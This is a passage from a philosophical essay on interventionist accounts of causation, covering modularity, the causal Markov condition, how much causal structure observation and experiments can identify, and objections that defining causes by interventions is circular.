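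Both sets of equations predict the same result for every trial in which each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. Mlodozeniec and colleagues construct a similar case for aspirin. They also question the usual practice of keeping all the error terms fixed when asking what would have happened to one person. If part of the error comes from small differences in how much aspirin a tablet contains, there is little reason to think a different tablet would have been off by the same amount.

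### Cartwright's toaster

Cartwright (2001) argued in *Modularity* that many causal systems are not modular. For example, when the bread in a toaster is done, a sensor expands and completes a circuit, which releases a lever. The lever pushes up the rack and breaks the circuit. If the system were modular in Cartwright's sense, the rack would have a cause of its own that could move it without affecting anything else the lever moves. But the rack is bolted to the lever, so it has to move with it.

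A network for the toaster would have one arrow from the lever to the rack and another from the lever to the circuit. If somebody holds the rack down, the deletion rule predicts that the lever will still move and break the circuit. In a real toaster, this also holds the lever down, so the circuit stays closed. A defender of the rule can correctly reply that this is not an intervention on the rack, since it also stops the lever. But it is then hard to find any intervention on the rack that leaves the toaster as it was.

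Cartwright also described a device sealed in a vacuum, which nobody can open without disturbing every part. If causation required modularity, either such a device would be impossible or its parts would not cause one another to do anything, even if they looked like ordinary causes. Cartwright found both conclusions odd.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman responded to this kind of case by arguing that a complete list of causes includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances, and that two effects of the same lever are unlikely to share all of these. The bolt, for example, helps to move the rack but does nothing to the circuit. Cartwright replied that the bolt is part of what makes the object this kind of toaster, and so belongs to the conditions under which the causal laws hold. Disturbances often destroy the connection between cause and effect, whereas modularity requires something that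 can adjust the effect while the connection stays in place.

I would not say that everything turns on how we classify the bolt.

Cartwright also argued, more practically, that people can test and use causal claims without modularity. Drug researchers, for example, use dummy pills to measure the placebo effect and then subtract it, rather than looking for a way to give the drug that avoids it. If recovery rises by 20 points with the drug and 8 with the dummy pill, and the drug's own effect adds to the placebo effect, the drug accounts for 12 points.

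Pearl defended modularity by arguing that claims about what would have happened are ambiguous without it. Cartwright answered that any definite rule for interpreting such claims removes the ambiguity, and that Pearl's rule may suit some systems but not others. This seems right, so users of the deletion rule need evidence that the particular system they are modelling is modular. In the treatment example, the rule is reasonable because doctors can change whom they treat without changing how the drug works in the body, at least while the wards are not full.

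### Does the causal Markov condition follow from manipulation?

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argued that anyone who thinks of causes as ways of manipulating effects is already committed to the causal Markov condition. Roughly, once the direct causes of X are fixed, any remaining variation in X must come from causes outside the model. If these affect other variables only through X, they work like small natural interventions on X. So if Y still varies with X, X causes Y. Therefore, if X does not cause Y, the two are independent once the direct causes of X are fixed.

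Cartwright's best-known counterexample is a chemical factory that succeeds in making its product on 80% of attempts and makes a pollutant on exactly the same attempts. Gebharter and Retzlaff give the probability of the pollutant as 0.8 when the factory is running, and about 1 when the product has also appeared. The causal Markov condition requires these probabilities to be equal. A network with arrows only from the factory to the two chemicals would predict both on 64% of attempts and just one on 32%, but the factory never makes just one.

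The usual reply is that the model omits a variable, such as whether the reaction took place. Once we know the value of that variable, the product gives no further information about the pollutant. Cartwright rules this out in her example by assuming that the factory is the only common cause and works by chance, and the philosopher Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. Gebharter and Retzlaff think the problem is real, and give the example of a stone on a mountaintop that breaks in two by chance, with one piece falling down each side. Someone who knows the weight of the whole stone can still work out the weight of one piece from the weight of the other. They propose adding such non-causal connections to the model, so that the condition applies to the dependencies that remain.

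Hausman and Woodward conceded that Cartwright had found gaps in their argument, and rebuilt it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they added that violating the condition would conflict with the common expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. Cartwright replied in *From metaphysics to method* (2006) that their proof was still invalid, and that its premise was about which tests show a relation to be causal, not whether causes can be used to manipulate effects. The factory shows why the premise matters. If chance alone decides whether the reaction succeeds, no omitted cause acts on the product separately from the pollutant, so the remaining variation in the product is nothing like an intervention on it.

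### Is ordinary probability enough?

Pearl has long held that probability alone cannot express causal claims, and wrote that "we need to enrich our language with a do-operator". The statistician Andrew Gelman found it baffling that Pearl wrapped statistical problems in a causal structure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues largely side with Gelman, arguing that ordinary probabilistic modelling is enough for causal inference and that the do-operator is a convenient shorthand.

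They write down one probability model that covers both the world as observed and the world after the intervention. For the treatment example, it would contain Z, X and Y for the patients in the data, and Z*, X* and Y* for patients under the new policy. The modeller assumes that severe cases are as common as before, that recovery depends on severity and treatment in the same way as before, and that X* no longer depends on Z*. The ordinary rules of probability then give a recovery rate of 70% when X* is "treated", without the do-operator.

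One example is a survey of people with headaches, who take more aspirin when the pain is worse. In one version of the model, people who take more aspirin have longer headaches, although doubling someone's dose would halve the headache's expected length. The joint model gets the direction of this effect right. The same approach can combine surveys with experiments or handle systems that are awkward to represent as a graph, such as a card game in which a die roll determines how many cards a player draws.

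In *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025) argue that probability distributions express only what Aristotle called knowledge-that, while predicting interventions requires knowledge-why. In Aristotle's example, one can infer that the planets are near because they do not twinkle, but their nearness is what causes them not to twinkle. This argument conflicts with Mlodozeniec and colleagues' view less than it appears to, because Eelink and colleagues have in mind a distribution over what people observe, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues add a second set of variables and assumptions about how the two sets are related.

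The model's causal content comes from those assumptions. Assuming that recovery depends on severity and treatment as before means assuming modularity, so Cartwright's objections apply whatever the notation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that data alone cannot justify such assumptions, and they give two examples of how a modeller could go wrong. Aspirin works partly by changing the body's prostaglandin levels, so a modeller who kept these at their old levels in the new world would remove much of the drug's effect. In the second example, an unrecorded fever might have influenced both how much aspirin people took and how long their headaches lasted, in which case the joint model would give a wrong answer, just as the deletion rule would.

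## How much about causes can be learned without experiments?

A causal Bayesian network correctly predicts the effects of interventions only if its graph is right, and observations often fit several graphs equally well. If two variables are correlated, the arrow between them could run either way. A third variable sometimes settles the direction, because graphs with three variables can differ in which variables they make independent.

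Suppose that rainfall (X) increases the number of mosquitoes in a district (Y), and mosquitoes increase malaria (Z). Rainy districts then have more malaria, but if rain acts only through mosquitoes, rainfall and malaria are independent among districts with equally many mosquitoes. We know that malaria doesn't cause rain, but someone who saw only three unlabelled columns of numbers couldn't rule that out. Eberhardt (2012) points out in *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* that the reversed chain, in which Z causes Y and Y causes X, implies the same independence, and so does a graph in which Y causes both X and Z.

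Two causes of one effect produce a different pattern. Suppose X is again rainfall, but Z is swamp drainage, and the two are unrelated. They become correlated among districts with the same number of mosquitoes, because a rainy district with few mosquitoes probably has good drainage.

| Graph | X and Z in all cases | X and Z among cases with the same Y |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Correlated | Independent |
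| X ← Y ← Z | Correlated | Independent |
| X ← Y → Z | Correlated | Independent |
| X → Y ← Z | Independent | Correlated |

Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved that this is the only kind of difference that matters. Two graphs imply the same independences if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, where a collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two others that are not themselves linked. Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, used this rule to count the classes of graphs that observation can tell apart. For three variables, the count is easy to check by hand:

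| Arrows in the graph | Graphs | Distinguishable classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 11 |

With two arrows, there are three choices for the middle variable, and each gives one class of three graphs and one collider. With three arrows, every pair is linked and no two variables are independent, so all six graphs belong to the same class. Only four of the 25 graphs, the empty graph and the three colliders, are alone in their class.

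Gillispie and Perlman counted classes by computer for up to ten variables, and at ten the average class contains fewer than four graphs. But this average gives every possible graph equal weight, and most possible graphs have many arrows. Researchers usually expect real causal structures to be sparse, with few arrows, and Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that classes of sparse graphs tend to be exponentially large. A sparse graph often contains many separate pairs in which one variable has no causes and is the only direct cause of the other. Reversing the arrow in such a pair doesn't change any independence, so twenty such pairs give over a million indistinguishable graphs.

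Investigators can learn more if they make stronger assumptions about the equations. In the earlier example of two normally distributed variables, A and B, no amount of data could show which caused the other. Now suppose a coin toss sets A to +1 or −1, and B is A plus the result of a second such toss. The variances and the covariance are the same as before. B always differs from A by exactly 1. The best linear prediction of A from B is B/2, which is exactly right when B is 2 or −2 but wrong by 1 when B is 0, so its error depends on B. An investigator who assumes that the error is independent of the cause can therefore conclude that A causes B.

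### Faithfulness and missing common causes

The causal Markov condition lets investigators infer a causal connection from a correlation. To learn more of the graph, they usually also assume faithfulness and causal sufficiency. Faithfulness means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, not because effects happen to cancel exactly. Causal sufficiency means that the data include every common cause of the variables.

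Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, shows how causes can be inferred from correlations, using the example of anxiety, body weight and high blood pressure. Suppose that anxiety and weight are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with blood pressure. Faithfulness implies that anxiety and weight have no causal connection. If no common cause is missing, an arrow must link blood pressure to each of them. Neither arrow can start at blood pressure, because anxiety and weight would then be correlated. So anxiety and weight both cause high blood pressure.

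Without faithfulness, anxiety might raise weight by one route and lower it equally by another, leaving the two uncorrelated. An investigator could then never rule out an arrow from data alone, because a graph that links every pair of variables can fit any probabilities. Without causal sufficiency, an unmeasured factor such as social class might cause both anxiety and high blood pressure, and treating anxiety might do nothing for blood pressure. Omitting an intermediate step is much less serious. If anxiety raises blood pressure through stress hormones, the claim that anxiety raises blood pressure is still true when the data leave out the hormones.

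According to Papineau, epidemiologists and social scientists tend to think that a careful choice of variables can often deal with hidden common causes, while enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only randomized trials. Both have a point, but sometimes a pattern in the data can rule out a hidden common cause. Zhang (2022) describes one such pattern in *On the unity between observational and experimental causal discovery* and credits it to Richard Scheines.

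To apply it to Papineau's example, suppose that strokes are correlated with blood pressure, but that among people with the same blood pressure, strokes are unrelated to anxiety and to weight. If a hidden factor raised both blood pressure and the risk of stroke, anxious people would tend to have less of that factor than calm people with the same blood pressure, and so would have fewer strokes. Since they don't have fewer strokes, blood pressure itself must cause strokes. The argument still relies on faithfulness, but it works even if social class explains the link between anxiety and blood pressure.

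### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem that shows why some such assumptions are unavoidable. The theorem concerns three kinds of question: what people will observe, what would happen if they intervened, and what would have happened to a particular individual if things had gone differently. For almost every system, knowing all the answers to one kind of question leaves some questions of the next kind open. "Almost" means that a system picked at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception, and there are no exceptions for the step from observing to intervening.

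In one of their examples, half of all patients get a treatment and half recover, with no correlation between the two. The obvious explanation is that the treatment does nothing. Another is that patients have two independent hidden traits, each present in half of them. Patients get the treatment only if they have both traits or neither, and anyone with the first trait recovers. The treatment would also cure patients who have only the second trait, but none of them ever gets it. Both explanations fit the observations, but treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50% under the first and raise it to 75% under the second.

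The second account violates both faithfulness and causal sufficiency, because the first trait is a hidden common cause of treatment and recovery but produces no correlation between them. An investigator who made both assumptions would reject this account even if it were true. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible despite their theorem, since investigators can combine data with assumptions about the causal graph.

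In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) collect several known results on what experiments and observation can identify. If no common cause is missing and faithfulness holds, experiments can always identify the graph. If no common cause is missing, all the equations are linear and the outside influences are not normally distributed, observation is enough to identify the graph. If common causes may be missing and investigators assume nothing else, observation can never identify the model.

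Ibeling and Icard also proved that data cannot verify some assumptions of this kind. Their result concerns using experiments to answer questions about individuals, such as whether an untreated patient would have recovered with treatment. No statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to settle such questions in general, even if investigators know the order in which the variables take their values.

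Woodward (2022), in *Responses*, makes the same point about observational methods, quoting Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out". An investigator who already knows that neither of two correlated variables causes the other can reasonably infer a common cause, but the correlation alone would not justify this conclusion.

### What experiments add

A single experiment can separate the three graphs that observation could not. Randomizing Y removes the arrows into it. If the chain runs from X to Z, Y will be unrelated to X but still correlated with Z. If the chain runs the other way, Y will be correlated only with X. If Y is a common cause, it will be correlated with both. Randomizing X instead could not separate the reversed chain from the common cause.

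Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, give the general rules behind the earlier figures for hard interventions on eight variables. They assume faithfulness, no loops, no unmeasured common causes, and enough data to detect every independence. If each experiment randomizes only one of N variables, N − 1 experiments are enough and, in the worst case, necessary. Ten variables can therefore require nine experiments. With only eight experiments, at least two variables would never be randomized, and the direction of an arrow between them might remain unknown.

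Randomizing several variables at once, independently of one another, reduces the number to log₂ N, rounded down, plus 1. For ten variables, log₂ N is about 3.3, so four experiments are enough. One way to design them is to number the variables from 0 to 9:

| Experiment | Variables to randomize |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 8, 9 |

The binary digits of each variable's number determine which experiments randomize it. Six is 0110 in binary, with ones in the second and third places counting from the right, so experiments 2 and 3 randomize variable 6. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair there is an experiment that randomizes just one of the two and shows whether it directly causes the other. If it does not, the other variable might still directly cause it. A second experiment settles this by randomizing only the other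 variable, or neither. For variables 6 and 7, experiment 1 randomizes only 7, and experiment 4 randomizes neither.

Three experiments would not be enough for ten variables. Each experiment either randomizes a variable or doesn't, so three experiments allow only eight different patterns. At least two of the variables would therefore share a pattern, and no experiment would randomize one without the other.

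The worst case is a graph that links every pair of variables. For other graphs, looking at observational data first often reduces the number of experiments needed. In one of Eberhardt's examples with five variables, the observed independences narrow 29,281 possible graphs to 12, and two well-chosen experiments are always enough to find the right one.

Hidden common causes make the task much harder. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines conjectured that N experiments on single variables would still suffice, but Eberhardt later showed that such experiments require some additional assumption about the form of the equations. Pepinsky (2014) found this result striking in *Single-intervention Experiments and Causal Discovery*, because experimenters value randomization for working whatever the underlying causal structure is. But a trial that randomizes X still measures X's total effect on Y. The difficulty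 is finding every arrow in the causal graph, including those that carry the effect from X to Y.

### Soft interventions and natural experiments

A soft intervention can sometimes replace a hard one even when a hidden common cause affects both variables. The randomly assigned payment from the earlier example can show that income affects health, provided the payment affects health only through income. A randomly assigned health treatment that raised incomes would show that health affects income. Eberhardt and Scheines compare the method to economists' use of instrumental variables, outside influences on a cause that affect the outcome only through that cause.

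Soft interventions do not always identify the causal graph. With three variables and a separate hidden common cause for each pair, Eberhardt and Scheines found two different graphs that soft interventions on all three variables could not distinguish. Hard interventions are more robust in such cases.

In a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange serves as the intervention. A lottery, for example, could stand in for the randomly assigned payment. Among people who bought the same number of tickets, chance decides who wins, so researchers could compare the later health of winners and losers. They would still have to consider whether winning affects health in some other way, for example because winners leave dangerous jobs. In any natural experiment, researchers need reasons to think that the change came from outside and acted only through the supposed cause.

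### Where the rules fail

Papineau discusses a well-known counterexample from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sea levels in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen over the last two centuries, so the two are correlated. Yet neither causes the other, and they need not have a common cause. Any two quantities that rise steadily will be correlated. Comparing the changes from year to year, instead of the levels, often removes the correlation. But an investigator has to notice the problem first, and collecting data from more years would not help them notice it.

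Selected samples can also mislead. Suppose that half of a population is anxious, half is overweight, and the two traits are unrelated, and that people have high blood pressure if and only if they are anxious, overweight or both. In a clinic that sees only people with high blood pressure, half of the anxious patients will be overweight, but all of the calm ones will be. Calming a patient would not make that patient gain weight, since the correlation comes entirely from who attends the clinic. The same phenomenon makes colliders detectable, and it does harm only when investigators don't realize that they have selected on a common effect.

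Effects that cancel exactly are a problem for faithfulness. Ibeling and Icard cite a proof that, for any given graph, such cancellations have probability zero if the strengths of the effects come from a smooth distribution. This is reassuring only where nothing adjusts the strengths to one another, and thermostats are designed to make such adjustments. Cold weather cools a house but also turns on the heating, and if the system works perfectly, the indoor temperature stays constant and is uncorrelated with both the weather and the heating. An investigator who assumed faithfulness would conclude that the heating has no effect on the temperature. Near-cancellation does not have probability zero, and in a small sample it can look just like independence.

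### Why interventionists can accept observational evidence

Even if causal claims are about interventions, people can find evidence for them without intervening, because what a claim means is a separate question from how people find out whether it is true. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer implies that fewer people would get the disease if an intervention stopped them from smoking. Researchers became convinced of this without ever randomly assigning people to smoke for decades.

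Zhang argues that observational methods are more like experiments than they seem. An experiment requires X to vary for reasons unrelated to Y or to Y's other causes. In the stroke example, anxiety and weight show that blood pressure varies in this way, although nobody set it. The investigator detects interventions after they have happened, whereas an experimenter knows about them in advance. Anxiety need not be the intervention itself, since it might only be a sign of some unrecorded influence on blood pressure, such as social class.

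In *Intervention and Experiment*, Mikhalevich denies both that scientists must intervene to uncover causal structure and that intervening gives better evidence when other things are equal. But other things are often unequal, because an experimenter who randomizes X knows where its variation came from, while an observer has to infer this using assumptions such as faithfulness. An interventionist can therefore prefer experiments for practical reasons and still accept good observational evidence, since both help show what would happen to Y if something changed X from outside.

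## Is it circular to define causes by interventions?

Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions, but his definition of an intervention also uses the word "cause". X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, but an intervention must cause X and must not cause Y except through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that critics who called manipulation theories circular have, in one sense, understated their case, because an intervention has to meet several causal conditions.

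The definition could therefore never explain causation to someone who had no concept of it, and Woodward accepts this. Circularity would be more damaging if it meant that nobody could find out whether X causes Y without already knowing the answer, or that the definition rules nothing out. Pearl's definition is more vulnerable to the charge than Woodward's, because Pearl's interventions must leave intact any mechanism that links X to Y, and it seems that one would have to know about that mechanism to recognize an intervention.

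### Starting from the experience of acting

Menzies and Price hoped to avoid circularity by starting from the experience of acting. They compared this to defining a word by pointing at examples. A child can learn the word "red" from seeing red things, without any theory of light, and might learn what "bringing about" means from the experience of doing it.

Nobody has experienced moving a continental plate, and the appeal to seismologists' models of earthquakes relies on the models resembling real earthquakes in causal respects.

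A defender of the theory might say that A causes B if B would change were people to manipulate A, whether or not they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this doesn't specify what situation to imagine. The very early universe was too hot for atoms, let alone people. Before asking what would happen if people changed something there, one has to decide what else about that universe would be different, and the everyday experience of pushing and pulling things doesn't help with that decision. An interventionist can answer that nothing should differ that would affect B except through A, but this answer uses the notion of a cause.

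Price (2014) replied in *Causation, Intervention and Agency* that the agency theory is closer to Woodward's than Woodward believes and has some advantages over it. Price conceded that the agency theory lacks some elements that Woodward was right to stress. If these include the causal conditions on an intervention, adding them would reintroduce the circularity.

### Using other causal facts

Woodward replies that testing whether X causes Y requires causal knowledge, but not knowledge of whether X causes Y. Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide who gets a drug. They need to know that the toss settles who takes it, that the toss affects recovery in no other way, and that nothing influences both the toss and recovery. These are all causal facts, but the researchers can know them without knowing whether the drug works. If patients who take the drug then recover more often, the researchers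 have learned a new causal fact from a correlation and causal facts they already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that something like this must be possible, because people do learn about causes from experiments.

This is a good reply, but it leaves open how researchers learned the old causal facts. If they needed an experiment to show that the toss has no other route to recovery, they would have to intervene on the toss, and would then need to know what else that intervention affected. According to McCain's *Interventionism Defended* (2015), Strevens raised this regress against Woodward in 2007. In practice, researchers stop at claims that nobody seriously doubts, such as that a coin toss does not cure people. So Woodward's reply answers the charge that the test presupposes its own result, but it doesn't show how anyone could gain causal knowledge without already having some.

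The interventionist definition does rule some things out, since it disagrees with other theories about particular cases. Suppose a gardener fails to water a plant and the plant dies. An intervention that made the gardener water the plant would have saved it, so for an interventionist the failure is a cause of its death. On process theories such as those of Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, the failure isn't a genuine cause, because no energy, momentum or other conserved quantity passes from the gardener to the plant.

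The theories also disagree about double prevention, in which one event prevents a second that would have prevented a third. If a thief steals the battery from a smoke alarm and the house later burns down, the theft prevented a warning that would have prevented the damage. Intervening to stop the theft would have changed what happened to the house, but no energy passed from the thief to the fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that if gravity had turned out to act instantly across empty space, interventionists would still have counted it as a cause, but process theorists would not.

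Most people would blame the gardener for not watering the plant, which favours the interventionist verdict. But an intervention that made a passing stranger water the plant would also have saved it, so by the same test the stranger's failure is a cause too, and interventionists need a further reason for not mentioning it. Cartwright calls the account "monolithic" because it lets one mark of causation override all the others, including physical contact. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts this description but replies that Cartwright gives no uncontroversial case in which the interventionist verdict is worse. Whoever is right, the interventionist definition is not empty, because it disagrees with rival definitions about particular cases such as the gardener's.

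### Bottled water and salty food

McCain notes that by "cause" in his conditions, Woodward meant "contributing cause", a variable that influences another along some route. But Woodward also defines contributing causes using interventions, and relative to a set of variables. In a 2007 review, Strevens argued that this relativity makes causation depend on one's perspective. A direct cause can harmlessly become indirect when someone adds an intermediate step to a model, but whether bottled water damages the heart at all should not depend on which variables a modeller chose.

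Woodward answered in 2008 that the definition really stated when a set of variables correctly *represents* X as a contributing cause of Y. X *is* a contributing cause of Y, without qualification, if at least one set of variables correctly represents it as one.

Strevens replied that this works only if adding variables to a set can never turn a cause into a non-cause. Otherwise, X could count as a cause because of one set with too few variables, even if every fuller set showed that it was not. Strevens then argued that adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause. An intervention on X must have no route to Y except through X, and new variables can reveal such a route, which shows that the supposed intervention wasn't one. If X counted as a cause only because of that intervention, it no longer counts as one.

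In Strevens's example, an experimenter wants to know whether bottled water causes heart disease, and gets people to drink more of it by feeding them salty food. Heart disease increases because the salt hardens their arteries. Strevens claimed that if the only variables are salty food, water and heart disease, the salty food counts as an intervention and water counts as a cause. Adding hardened arteries to the variables reveals a route from salty food to heart disease that bypasses water, so water no longer counts as a cause.

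A second version adds red wine. Salty food makes some people drink water and others drink wine, and the wine protects the heart enough to cancel the harm from the salt. Suppose, for example, that salt raises everyone's risk by 5 percentage points, half the people respond by drinking wine, and wine lowers their risk by 10 points. The average risk doesn't change, so salty food seems to have no effect on the heart. But the risk rises by 5 points among those who respond by drinking water, so drinking water seems to be the cause.

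McCain argues that salty food is not an intervention even in the smallest set. An experimenter could lock people in a room with a fixed amount of water and nothing to eat but salty food. More salt would mean more heart disease even though the amount of water stayed the same, so salty food has a route to heart disease that bypasses water. Strevens might insist that wine has to be available, since the example concerns people who can choose it. McCain replies that the experimenter could make people drink so much water that they wouldn't want wine.

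This deals with both examples, and I think McCain is right that they don't show causation to be relative. But Strevens also posed a dilemma about the word "cause" in the definition of an intervention. If it means "cause relative to this set of variables", then what counts as an intervention can change as the set grows. If it means "cause" without qualification, then Woodward has explained unqualified causation in terms of itself. McCain takes the first option and argues that the change does no harm. However, his locked room shows something about salt only if we make another causal assumption, that locking people in it doesn't affect the heart by some other route. According to Papineau, Strevens also argued that Woodward will always be left with some undischarged assumption that effects are not cancelling out, as they do in the version with wine. Papineau leaves open whether Woodward can avoid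 this, but would not be surprised if Woodward could not.

### Laws with independent inputs

Papineau thinks a different theory can avoid the circle. Woodward holds, in effect, that C causes E if C and E would be correlated when an intervention produced C. Papineau asks why Woodward did not go further and define causes as whatever the rules for inferring causes from correlations imply. The "other causes" in the definition of an intervention could then be defined in terms of correlations too.

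Papineau once defended a theory of that kind but now rejects it, because effects can cancel out. If the two effects of birth control pills on thrombosis cancel exactly, pills and thrombosis are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with pregnancy. The usual rules then imply that both pills and thrombosis cause pregnancy, which is absurd in the case of thrombosis. Causation must therefore be more than patterns of correlation.

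Papineau's proposal is that X causes Y if and only if X comes before Y in an ordered system of deterministic laws whose outside inputs are independent of one another. "Before" refers to the order of the equations, not to time. In a simplified version of the earlier blood pressure example, let

H = W + A + E,

where H is blood pressure, W is weight, A is anxiety and E is everything else that matters, all in suitable units. W, A and E are independent of one another. As algebra, one could equally well write

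W = H − A − E,

as if blood pressure determined weight. But if blood pressure came first in the system, its outside input would be W + A + E, while the outside input to weight would be −A − E. Both contain A and E, so they are not independent. Only the original order has independent inputs, which is why weight causes high blood pressure and not the reverse.

If this works, it defines causation in terms of laws and probabilities, without mentioning causes. It also handles the case of the pills, because the laws still connect them to thrombosis when the correlation vanishes. But independent outside influences don't always determine the direction of causation. In the earlier example of two normally distributed variables, A and B, the outside influences were independent whichever variable was treated as the cause.

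Papineau recognizes that some systems of this kind reverse the direction of causation. He replies that some of them are not genuinely lawlike, some cannot be extended to include further quantities, and some ignore the difference between large-scale and microscopic quantities. Suppose A causes B, and a third quantity also influences B but is unrelated to A. Equations in which B causes A can include the third quantity only if its influences on A cancel exactly. To exclude equations with this exact cancellation as well, Papineau would presumably have to say that they are not genuine laws, but he takes no position on what laws are.

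The theory also assumes determinism, which most interpretations of quantum mechanics reject. Measurements on entangled particles can be correlated in ways that no ordinary common cause explains. Papineau answers that these correlations appear only under carefully controlled conditions, and that elsewhere the laws produce the same patterns of correlation as deterministic laws would.

On this view, interventions add nothing to the analysis of causation. Saying that a treatment would be correlated with recovery under an intervention just means that the two are correlated among patients who are alike in the other causes of recovery. In the earlier treatment example, the recovery rate was 20 points higher with treatment at either level of severity, and a randomized trial would show the same difference. This is a strong argument against the view that causation consists in what interventions would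 do. It matters less to someone who, like Woodward, wants to know what a causal claim commits one to, since the prediction about the trial is correct regardless of what makes it true.

In *Reply to Jim Woodward's Comments on Wolfgang Spohn's Laws of Belief*, Spohn traces the disagreement to the order of explanation. He thinks Woodward follows the order in which people find out about causes, while his own theory follows the order in which the concepts depend on one another. Roughly, Spohn counts one event as a direct cause of a later one if supposing the first makes the second more credible, given everything else that happened before the second. The definition isn't circular, because "everything else that happened before" doesn't mention causes. But it builds the direction of time into causation. And since no experimenter could hold the whole past fixed, the definition, which is meant to say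 what causes are, is much less useful for finding them.

Some critics make a related demand for truth-makers. They hold that if a claim about what would happen is true, something that actually exists or happens must make it true, such as a law of nature or a physical process. If they are right, one could explain causation directly by those laws or processes and leave interventions out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the demand conflates two ideas. Suppose that patients would be more likely to recover if an intervention gave them a certain drug. There is surely a biochemical explanation for this, whether or not anyone knows it. But it doesn't follow that one can describe the biochemistry without referring to what would happen under other conditions, and it is an open question whether anyone can describe laws and mechanisms that way. On Papineau's theory, laws make causal claims true,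 but the theory leaves this question open because it is neutral about what laws are.

### Omar and Sofia

Even a perfect definition of causation would not tell experimenters which of their actions are interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary conversation about the same variables A and B. Omar has measured both and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and tells Omar to test this by setting B to 5. If she is right, this won't affect A, which will still have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Omar tries three times:

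| Attempt | A | B | Sofia's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average 2, variance 4 | Average 0, variance 7 | Omar did not set B to 5 |
| 2 | Always 1 | Always 5 | Omar intervened on A as well |
| 3 | Average 0, variance 1 | Always 5 | A causes B, as she predicted |

Together, the responses make the test worthless, although each sounds reasonable on its own. Sofia accepts an action as an intervention on B alone only if A stays as it was, which is what she predicted. Her prediction would therefore come true even if B caused A. Someone who believed that B causes A could likewise send Omar back until A averaged 2.5, and then declare that view confirmed.

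Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the problem is not just Sofia's stubbornness. They list four requirements for deciding which actions count as which interventions:

- D1: If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- D2: An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- D3: Whether an action counts as a certain intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
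- D4: An action does not count as an intervention if it creates dependencies between variables that the graph does not allow.

Anyone who accepts all four is in Sofia's position. Suppose an action changes the probabilities and counts as a certain intervention, such as setting B to 5. By D4, its result is compatible with the graph, so there is some intervention, perhaps on every variable at once, for which the model predicts exactly this result. By D1, the action counts as that intervention too. By D3, it still counts as setting B to 5. By D2, the model must predict the same result for both, so its prediction for setting B to 5 was correct. So no experiment can refute any model that fits the observational data.

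To make a model testable, one has to give up at least one requirement, and each way of doing so has a cost:

| Given up | What counts as an intervention | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Only actions that cut every variable they change off from its usual causes | An action that cuts off one variable and merely shifts another can refute a correct model |
| D2 | Any action that gives a variable the intended value, whatever else it changes | An action that changes two variables at once can refute a correct model |
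| D3 | Actions that match a prediction on a list, and otherwise the first intervention in a fixed order that the action could be | The verdict depends on the list and the order |
| D4 | Actions that leave the rules for the other variables alone, even if they create new dependencies | No experiment can refute a graph that links every pair of variables |
| D1 and D2 | Only the simplest action that gives a variable the intended value | Someone has to decide what makes an action simple |

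If Sofia gives up D2, Omar's third attempt refutes the view that B causes A, because A did not average 2.5. But his second attempt then counts as setting B to 5, so it refutes her own view too, even if Omar was just clumsy. If she gives up D1 instead, the second attempt counts as setting both variables and doesn't refute her view. But the first attempt then counts as a change to A alone, because B still varied with A, and Sofia's model wrongly predicts that B would have averaged 2.

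Giving up D3 makes the test arbitrary, and giving up D4 doesn't help Omar and Sofia, because their graph has only two variables and a link between them.

The appeal to simplicity is closer to what scientists do. Suppose researchers pay inactive people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week and measure the effect on their hearts. If the participants also start exercising to protect themselves, the study no longer shows what smoking does. A natural explanation is that starting to exercise as well is not the simplest way to take up smoking.

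But people can disagree about what is simple. In another example, a person can go to one of three places on the left, two of which bring a reward, or to one of three on the right, only one of which does. According to the model, going left brings a reward two times in three. This is correct if the simplest way of going left is to pick one of the three places at random. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the person always goes to the nearest place on the left, which has no reward.

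Scientists can usually rely on protocols and a shared sense of what a proper experiment looks like. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that this is always enough, for instance when a language model proposes experiments and judges the results while a human carries them out. They add that it is unclear whether different ways of training a language model to be more honest are the same intervention.

Woodward has a partial answer to the impossibility result. Jørgensen and colleagues describe an action only by the probabilities it produces, but Woodward's conditions concern how the action works. Suppose that A and B are the temperatures of two rooms, and that in the second attempt Omar used a heater that warmed both. The heater affected A by a route that bypassed B, so using it was not an intervention on B with respect to A, regardless of the thermometer readings. Sofia therefore has a reason, independent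 of her prediction, to reject the attempt.

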